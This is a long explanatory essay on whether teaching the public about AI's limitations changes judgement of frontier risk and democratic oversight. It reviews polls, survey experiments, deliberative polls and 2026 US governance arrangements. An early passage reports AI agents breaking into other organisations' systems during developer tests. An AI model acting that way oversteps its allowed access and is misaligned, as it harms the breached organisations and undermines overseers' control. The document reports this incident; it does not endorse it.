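# Whether public understanding of AI changes democratic oversight of frontier development

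## The question and how it can be tested

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the next ones in development. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The same model can draft a letter, write software and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so it poses very different kinds of danger. Frontier risk means large-scale harm from frontier AI, such as loss of human control over a system or help with weapons that could kill very many people. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information or lost privacy.

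Present harms and loss of control overlap in places. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Those break-ins are harms that have already happened, and they are also evidence about loss of control.

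Lessons about AI for the general public usually cover its current limitations, meaning what AI systems do badly or cannot do at a given date. For example, a chatbot may invent a court case or give two different answers to the same question. The definition includes a date because some limitations last only months.

The question has two parts. The first is whether people who learn what AI can and cannot do now become better or worse at judging frontier risk. The second is whether any change in their judgement affects democratic oversight, meaning control over AI developers through elections, legislatures, regulators, ballots or bodies of citizens. Each part needs its own evidence, because a class could improve everyone's judgement without changing the law. The evidence is also limited, as most studies measured opinions about present uses of AI rather than judgement of frontier risk.

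### Who oversees frontier developers at the end of 2026

In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, oversight rests largely on what the companies agree to do. The large ones publish safety frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the resulting reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted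 that nobody had announced a way to enforce it and described it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over legislation.

The federal government also examines models before release, again on a voluntary basis. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. That part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it to the public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing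 AI models remains hidden* (2026). According to that report, officials gave the details only to the companies at a closed meeting and left out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The word "voluntary" may overstate the companies' freedom. In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to take two of its best models offline, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whom officials approved one by one. An analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quoted called the arrangement soft compliance and said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

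Elsewhere, the law plays a larger role. California and New York have their own AI safety laws, and California's requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act to tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and publishes some of its findings.

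The public can influence this system in only a few ways. People elect legislators and presidents. They can also sue, answer a regulator's consultation, vote in a local ballot on a data centre, or sit in a citizens' assembly if a government convenes one. None of this lets them see a classified threshold. Even senators have had trouble finding out the criteria, and five Democrats wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what they were. Secrecy therefore limits what better public judgement could do for the present American arrangements. Voters who understood cyber risk perfectly could not tell whether the NSA had set its threshold too high, but they could still judge whether the threshold should be secret, whether tests should be compulsory, and who should have the power to stop a release.

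### Three rival expectations

If a woman with no technical training attends a public class and watches a chatbot confidently invent a court case, how, if at all, does her view of the risks of frontier AI change?

A person who learns more about AI may become a better judge of its danger. She could learn to ask separately what a model can do, how well its makers control it, and how quickly both are changing. Her estimate of the danger may rise or fall, but it would follow the evidence more closely, and the rules she supports would better fit that estimate. Most arguments for public education about AI rest on this expectation.

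A sceptic about such classes would expect them to lower support for rules on future models. On this view, people who learn that today's models get citations wrong will find it harder to believe that later ones could end civilisation, and will start to see company heads' warnings as advertising.

The same invented court case can also cause alarm, because the developer did not want the chatbot to make things up, could not prevent it, and sold the product anyway. Someone who reasons like this sees a failure of control, expects such failures to do more harm as the systems gain power, and so becomes more supportive of strict rules.

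Learning that AI is unreliable can reasonably reassure or alarm people, depending on how the harm would come about. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats several times a year among AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists most often expected that an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage would come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Unreliability makes infrastructure errors more likely but makes a model a weaker attacker. A student who has understood the lesson about unreliability should therefore worry more about infrastructure errors and less about cyberattacks, and a single question about "how dangerous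 AI is" would not detect that change.

Beliefs about speed matter too. The same panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert's probabilities were these:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

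A class on AI's current limitations might convince students that progress will be slow. Lowering their estimate of frontier risk would then be logical, but it would be a mistake if those limitations were about to disappear. The weak step would be inferring that AI will not do something soon because it cannot do it now. Few lessons about chatbots address this inference.

The class may also have no effect, if people base their views of frontier risk on their politics or their general trust in companies. Any serious test has to be able to show that the class made no difference.

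### Scoring judgement without an answer key

It is much harder to establish whether a class improved people's opinions than whether it changed them, because nobody knows the true size of frontier risk. Waiting to see what happens will not help much. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, the first person will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so an observer who started with no preference between them would favour the first by only 11 to 10. A catastrophe would favour the second much more strongly, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

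Expert opinion is a tempting benchmark for public understanding. In the LEAP wave of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of the major harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. By that benchmark, a course that raised lay people's estimate from 35% to 60% would look like a success.

But medians don't show how widely the experts' forecasts vary. In an earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were saying about imminent superintelligence. Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk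 and P(doom)?* that even specialists are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam drew on a University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded that it suggested the researchers were not concerned.

Expert estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, and a different mix might well have produced different medians. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts in that study judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to reach that level by 2030. LEAP's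 1% estimate for the same year assumes rapid progress and refers to the death of a tenth of humanity, so both figures could be right. A student who hears only that "experts say 5%" or "experts say 1%" has learnt almost nothing, and repeating the number shows only that the student remembers it.

More teaching about the pace of AI might not settle such disputes either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced experts' disagreement about those effects mainly to different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less to disagreement about how soon such systems would arrive. This finding may not apply to frontier risk, but it is a reason to ask people separately about how soon such systems will arrive and what they will do. Movement towards expert opinion is therefore a weak test, except where experts largely agree.

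Other measures do not need an agreed figure for frontier risk. The simplest is whether people get facts right. For example, American law does not require a federal licence before a company releases a frontier model, and a person who thinks it does will misjudge what a new rule would add. People need to know such facts to form a good opinion about oversight, but knowing them is far from enough.

Forecasts about nearer events allow a test of calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% should occur. LEAP's second wave asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A common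 way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that lower scores are better. For an event that happens, forecasts of 50% and 10% score as follows:

(0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

One event reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so a fair test needs dozens. Some of these events can be closely related to frontier oversight. For example, the median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. However, skill at forecasting events a few years away may not carry over to rare disasters late in the century.

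Researchers can test whether people's policy choices are consistent with their beliefs without knowing how events will turn out. A respondent who expects catastrophe within ten years but opposes any rule on developers would need to explain why, as would one who thinks the danger is imaginary but wants a total ban because of it. The comparison has to stay within one person's answers, since people with the same forecast can want different things. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as worker retraining, while the public supported those along with broader ones such as a job guarantee and a universal basic income. That evidence doesn't show that either group is inconsistent, because they may weigh security against cost differently.

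Researchers can also ask the same people again, because an opinion that disappears within a month was probably never much of a judgement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute did this with its own panel, repeating a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on human society by 2040. Stability is harder to interpret in AI than in most subjects. Much happened in that year, and a forecaster who ignored all of it would still look stable. A comparison group that hears the same news but has not taken the class helps researchers tell whether people's answers changed because they forgot what they were taught or because they learned something new.

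The most demanding measure, and probably the best, is whether people respond to good arguments and resist bad ones. A researcher could give some respondents a sound argument that a limitation matters for frontier risk, and give others a flawed argument of equal length and confidence. If both groups change their views by the same amount, the respondents are persuadable but are not distinguishing good arguments from bad. Choosing the arguments is difficult because experts disagree about which ones are flawed on contested questions. The researcher therefore has to use plain errors, such as a conclusion that does not follow from its premises.

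Someone could pass all these tests and still be wrong about frontier risk. The tests provide evidence about how a person arrives at a view, and there is a democratic case for judging that process instead of the view itself. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) make this case in *DeliberationBench* for chatbots' influence on political opinion, arguing that people who disagree about which way opinions ought to move can still agree on whether the process that moved them was legitimate. They use the deliberative poll as their standard of legitimacy. That suits their purpose, but it would be circular here, because whether deliberation improves judgement of frontier risk is one of the things in doubt.

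### Three methods

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different information and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough respondents, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so the researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the information. Hewitt and colleagues ran such an experiment with 4,088 Americans, each of whom talked with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. Among those who discussed policy, opinions tended to shift in the directions that earlier deliberative polls had found on the same proposals. The control group showed no sign of this pattern, so merely using a chatbot does not explain it.

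The spread of opinion narrowed in the original deliberative polls but widened slightly after the AI conversations, although not clearly more than in the control group. Similar average shifts can come from rather different processes, and a study that reports only the average will not show this. Six of the twelve topics concerned chatbots and none concerned frontier risk.

Survey experiments are cheap and good at isolating a cause. However, participants usually read the information for a few minutes and answer questions immediately afterwards. The results therefore show how a message affects people's first reactions, but seldom whether the effect remains after a week or after an argument with a neighbour.

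A deliberative poll estimates what the whole public would think about an issue if it had the time and the means to study it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and his laboratory at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls. Organisers draw a random, representative sample and ask its members for their opinions. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the original questions again.

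Other events can change people's opinions while they deliberate, so a before-and-after comparison alone does not isolate the effect of deliberation. Better studies therefore add a control group of comparable people who answer both questionnaires but do not deliberate. Researchers then subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants, a calculation called a difference in differences. The 2021 American poll on climate and energy had 962 participants and a control group of 661.

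In a hypothetical experiment, five hundred people spend a weekend studying frontier AI, and five hundred others only fill in the same questionnaires. Both groups say whether the government should be able to block a model's release on safety grounds.

| | In favour before | In favour after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Control group | 45% | 50% | +5 points |

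The estimated effect of the weekend is 20 − 5 = 15 points. The control group's five-point change reflects everything else that happened, such as news of a hacking incident. The groups can start at different levels, but the calculation assumes that the participants would also have moved by five points if they had stayed at home. If people who accept such invitations follow AI news more closely, the hacking story alone might have moved them by ten points, and the weekend's real effect would be 20 − 10 = 10 points.

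The fifteen-point shift also shows only that opinions changed. To show that they improved, the organisers would have to add some of the measures above, such as factual questions, forecasts or a second interview months later. A standard deliberative poll also can't show which part of the weekend changed people's opinions, because every participant gets the briefing, the discussion and the experts together. Balancing a panel on frontier risk is hard too. Pairing one worried expert with one unworried expert suggests that the field is evenly split, which may not be true, but any other ratio invites the accusation that the organisers fixed the result.

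A citizens' assembly produces recommendations rather than the percentages that come from a deliberative poll. Organisers choose its members by stratified lottery, so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. Assemblies often have 100 to 150 members, who meet over several weekends. They hear from specialists and interested parties, deliberate with facilitators, and settle by consensus or vote on a text that goes to a government or parliament. Unlike people answering a questionnaire, members have time to find the weak points in a proposal and write a better one.

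An assembly is a poor measuring instrument because it is small, it often has no control group, and its members know they are writing for an audience. If an assembly asks for strict rules on frontier models, its report gives the reasons that persuaded its members, but it doesn't show how much the lessons changed their views or whether a second assembly with different speakers would have asked for the same rules.

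## What people know about AI and how it relates to worry

Anyone who joins a class or an assembly on AI arrives with some idea of how it works, and among Americans that idea is often wrong. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put factual questions about chatbots to 2,301 American adults, then published their data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers. Nearly everyone (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew how:

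| Question | Correct answer | Chose it | Most popular wrong answer | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote rules for it | 33% |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| What does it mean for AI to hallucinate? | It makes things up | 51% | It creates images in its mind | 21% |

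On the second question, another 21% thought the chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

Regular users did no better on that question, with 27% getting it right and 44% choosing the database. Non-users did slightly better on hallucination, 52% to 49%, but that gap may be chance, because the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and is larger for any part of it. Frequent users and college graduates did know more about how AI learns to write.

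The database answer may be less wrong than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. The model still composes its reply by predicting words, but some of the 45% may have had web search in mind.

The misconception that probably matters most for frontier risk is that programmers write an AI's rules. If they did, they could find the rule behind any bad behaviour and delete it. Worry about loss of control starts from the fact that developers train a model on data and cannot fully predict what it will do. Someone who believes in handwritten rules therefore has a sensible reason to dismiss that worry. Mishra did not check whether people with this belief worried less.

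### Use, worry and trust in 2026

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February and published in June. It found that 49% of adults used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. A quarter used them daily. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive effect and 31% an equal mix. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

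Two thirds (67%) had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% felt the same about companies' ability to develop and use it responsibly. The overall figure for government had risen by only five points since 2024, but the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. It seems unlikely that learning about AI regulation pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so these answers probably depend a good deal on who is in office.

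Later polls showed no sign that the worry was fading. In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, nearly the same as Pew's February figure. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that support for more regulation was 66% in October, up six points from December 2025.

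Answers to most of these questions don't show whether people are worried about present harms or frontier risk. A person may think AI is moving too fast because of layoffs, faked videos or the prospect of a system that nobody can switch off. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but even this answer could mean only that they want, for example, a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis.

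Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. Those 73% could also hold very different views of how likely extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may well be concerned about it.

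### Do people who know more worry more?

How knowledge of AI relates to worry depends on what counts as knowledge. Researchers have tested people on facts, asked how well informed they feel, recorded how often they use AI and noted which dangers come to mind. These measures can give different results, and few studies combine any of them with a question about frontier risk.

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used the last approach with 960 Americans. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, most about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. Some participants read only this and described something that could go wrong. Others also read that Waso had suggested a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely such a failure was. The scenarios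 covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight experts checked which kind each one illustrated.

When participants had to imagine a failure themselves, 27% of the answers described hallucination and 28% described other kinds of poor output. Very few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data. The researchers' explanation is that people notice failures they can see in a chatbot's answers and miss those that begin earlier, in a developer's decisions. If so, this would matter for oversight of frontier companies, because a regulator who wants to prevent harm has to examine what developers do before release.

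However, failing to mention a danger is weak evidence of not knowing about it. Most scenarios asked readers to imagine being an ordinary user, and someone imagining dinner with a friend has little reason to bring up criminals. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Each version of each scenario also had only about 20 readers, and 93% of participants already used generative AI, a far higher share than in the general population. None of the scenarios concerned loss of control or mass-casualty weapons.

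Among the same participants, users were overwhelmingly positive about both AI's abilities and its impact, while most non-users were negative about both. But the pattern reverses when comparing age groups rather than individuals. According to Pew figures in Search Engine Journal, 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the under-30s expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people over 50. These patterns can both hold if young users are more hopeful than young non-users, but young people in general are gloomier for some other reason, such as their job prospects.

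Use and knowledge of AI may also relate to worry in different ways. Li and colleagues cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Liking AI does not imply opposing rules for it either. Navigator Research found that even the heaviest users wanted more regulation.

A German survey included a question closer to frontier risk. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people and asked, among other things, how well informed they felt about AI, whether they feared it would become uncontrollable and whether there should be legal requirements for it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps how each answer helps predict others. In this model, 40% strongly agreed that they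 feared uncontrollable AI and another 30% somewhat agreed. Legal requirements had 90% support.

How well informed people felt was almost unrelated to either view, accounting for 0.9% of the variation in fear of uncontrollable AI and 0.5% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Other attitudes mattered far more. Of those who strongly feared losing control, 48% thought the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear. People who worried about a present harm were also more likely to worry about control. Of those who strongly expected AI to spread more false information, 56% strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed that it would spread more.

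This is some evidence that feeling informed has little to do with worry about frontier AI, but it is weak evidence about actual knowledge, because people often misjudge how much they know. Nine in ten respondents already wanted legal requirements, which leaves little variation for knowledge to explain. The survey also took place about seven months after ChatGPT's release, when most respondents had far less experience of AI than they would now.

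### How a correlation can mislead

Even if a survey properly tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who passed worried less about frontier AI, it would not show that teaching the others would calm them. People who know a lot about AI differ from those who don't in many other ways, and some of those differences affect worry directly.

Education may affect both what people know about AI and how much they worry about it. Mishra found that college graduates did better on the questions about learning and hallucination, and they may also differ from other people in how safe they feel in their jobs. Occupation can have a similar effect. White-collar workers recognised hallucination more often than blue-collar and service workers did, and a programmer may know how a model works, earn money from it and also fear being replaced by it.

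Attitudes toward AI also vary with trust and party. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, studied a representative American survey from 2023 that covered measures as strong as banning some advanced AI. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government more tended to support restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology were less likely to. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If trust or party also influences what people read about AI, it will produce a link between knowledge and worry.

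In the German data, people who were more interested in AI tended to feel better informed and more optimistic about it. Of those very strongly interested, 51% saw AI mainly as an opportunity, compared with 21% of those with no interest at all.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 are AI enthusiasts. They enjoy reading about AI, so 70% of them pass a test on how it works. Because they like technology, only 30% of them worry about frontier risk. Among the other 600, 20% pass and 60% worry. Within each group, those who pass and those who fail are equally worried, so knowledge has no effect on worry.

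| | Passed | Of these, worried | Failed | Of these, worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 280 | 84 | 120 | 36 |
| Others | 120 | 72 | 480 | 288 |
| Everyone | 400 | 156 (39%) | 600 | 324 (54%) |

In the bottom row, people who understand AI are 15 points less worried than people who don't. But a course that brought everyone up to a pass would still leave 48% of the population worried, because it would not turn anyone into an enthusiast. A pollster who saw only the bottom row would probably predict a fall to 39%.

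The same mechanism can hide a real effect. If everything else stayed the same but passing the test made a person in either group 15 percentage points more likely to worry, 126 enthusiasts and 90 others among those who passed would be worried. That is 216 out of 400, or 54%, the same share as among those who failed. The survey would show no relationship between knowledge and worry, even though teaching people about AI would make them considerably more likely to worry.

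Researchers can control for enthusiasm, education, trust and party if they have measured them, but they can never be sure they have measured everything that matters. They may also get the direction of causation wrong, because someone who is already frightened of AI may read up on it out of fear. The model used by Cremaschi and colleagues could not have detected this, because it did not allow attitudes to influence people's interest or information-seeking.

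Trends over time also can't settle whether hearing about AI makes people worry. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026), the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. Concern grew over roughly the same period. Hearing about AI may have made people more anxious, but AI also became far more powerful in those years, which could explain the increased worry.

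Knowledge might also affect how people respond to an argument, even if it doesn't change their opinions by itself. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that a message about automation replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. A correlation between knowledge and support would not show this kind of effect.

### Trust that becomes more selective

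The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether people who learn about AI rely on it more sensibly. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use and evaluate AI, does not simply raise or lower trust. Its main example is an experiment in which Chiang and Yin (2022) taught lay people about machine learning. Participants then relied on a model when it performed well and withheld trust when its output was uncertain or flawed.

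A single question about trust could easily miss such an improvement. Suppose a tool is usually right about routine cases and often wrong about unusual ones, and the two are equally common. Before a lesson, a user accepts its advice 70% of the time in both kinds of case. Afterwards, she accepts it 90% of the time in routine cases and 50% of the time in unusual ones. Her average acceptance rate is still 70%, but she now makes fewer mistakes.

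Other studies in the review also fit this picture, but less closely. In research on medical AI, general digital literacy increased trust while AI literacy reduced it. Teachers who understood AI better saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern. A panel study in the United States, Spain and Chile found that AI literacy affected trust in AI-generated news only indirectly, through people's attitudes to AI. People with moderate AI literacy tended to have the best-calibrated trust, while the most experienced users sometimes relied on AI too much.

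The review also contains a warning about teaching mainly through AI's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people were more likely to reject a predictive algorithm after seeing it err even once. A class that shows a chatbot inventing a court case could therefore leave students distrusting everything AI produces, which is as indiscriminate as trusting all of it. Haritz and colleagues argue that students need to understand why an error happened so they can tell where to expect others. They propose a method for teaching this but have not yet tested whether it improves trust.

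It is unclear how much of this skill would carry over to frontier risk. People can learn when to rely on a chatbot because they can check its work. A lawyer who looks up a case the chatbot invented finds out within minutes that it doesn't exist, and will be more careful with the next one. Voters can't check in this way whether a company's safeguards would hold for a model it hasn't built yet. They could still apply the same habit to a developer's safety report by asking which conditions the company tested and whether the next model will face different ones. The studies in the review measured trust in tools that people were using or might use, so they don't show whether people who study AI go on to ask such questions.

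## Whether attention to present harms and to extinction compete

A public class on AI usually spends most of its time on present harms and everyday mistakes. If people can worry about only so much, the class might leave them less concerned about frontier risk. Public debate has mostly been about the opposite effect. Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention and resources away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar*, an article critical of this view, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar arguments in the work of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and of David Thorstad, who adds that talk of extinction helps companies look safety-minded while they face less pressure over the harm they cause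 now.

The hypothesis that attention to extinction competes with attention to present harms could be true of individual readers, who might care less about biased AI decisions after reading about extinction. It could also be true of institutions, since a parliament with one afternoon to discuss AI might spend it all on extinction. Experiments on readers can test only the claim about individuals.

### Five headlines about AI

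Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but did not sample randomly from either population.

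Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about immediate risks, and one about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

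The extinction headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These were the changes:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
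| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed by chance if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear to be confirmed even if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

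Six of the seven estimates are positive, although only one is clearly different from zero. The one negative estimate is a fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. This fall narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not appear again in the larger June experiment.

The June figures also show roughly how large a fall could have gone unnoticed. An estimate of 0.11 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, which gives this 95% confidence interval:

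0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = −0.18 to +0.40

Based on the June evidence, the extinction headlines are unlikely to have lowered the perceived impact of present harms by more than about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. A larger fall is still possible given the May result, but the headlines seem unlikely to have distracted individual readers much from present harms.

Another conclusion from the experiments is less secure. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that participants had only rated catastrophes as less likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. That is strange when one of the outcomes is human extinction,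 but the scale may partly explain it, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only slightly higher.

### The comparison in the other direction

For public education about today's AI, it matters more whether reading about present harms lowers concern about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because some participants read only about immediate risks and then rated existential ones. Their article charts those ratings for the June experiment but reports no estimate or test of the effect. The data are public, so someone else could calculate it. Until then, it would be a mistake to assume that the effect is the same in both directions, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Mowshowitz's post. A person might add extinction to their existing worries about AI after reading about it, yet decide after reading about biased hiring software that bias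 is the "real" problem and extinction is a fantasy.

Another American survey experiment, from May 2024 and with about 3,000 participants, comes a little closer to an answer. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another group read 405 words on how AI could make the same things worse, for example because students might no longer learn to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

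Compared with the control group, people who read an article about AI's risks rated its future effects on daily life 0.80 points lower, and people who read one about its benefits rated those effects 0.40 points higher. The risk article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not measurably reduce it.

The questionnaire did not mention extinction or loss of control. The closest item was whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, and the risk article raised agreement with it by 0.31 points. People who had just read largely about everyday harms therefore became more cautious about future releases too, which one would not expect if the two concerns competed. But "problems that might arise" could mean more everyday harms. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers excluded anyone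 who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to rush through. The remaining readers may therefore have been more conscientious than the control group.

A study of short stories has the same gap. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about one AI harm, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. All the stories increased concern, and stories about an individual victim increased it more than statistics did. The experiment measured concern about AI risks in general, so the rise could consist entirely of worry about deepfakes.

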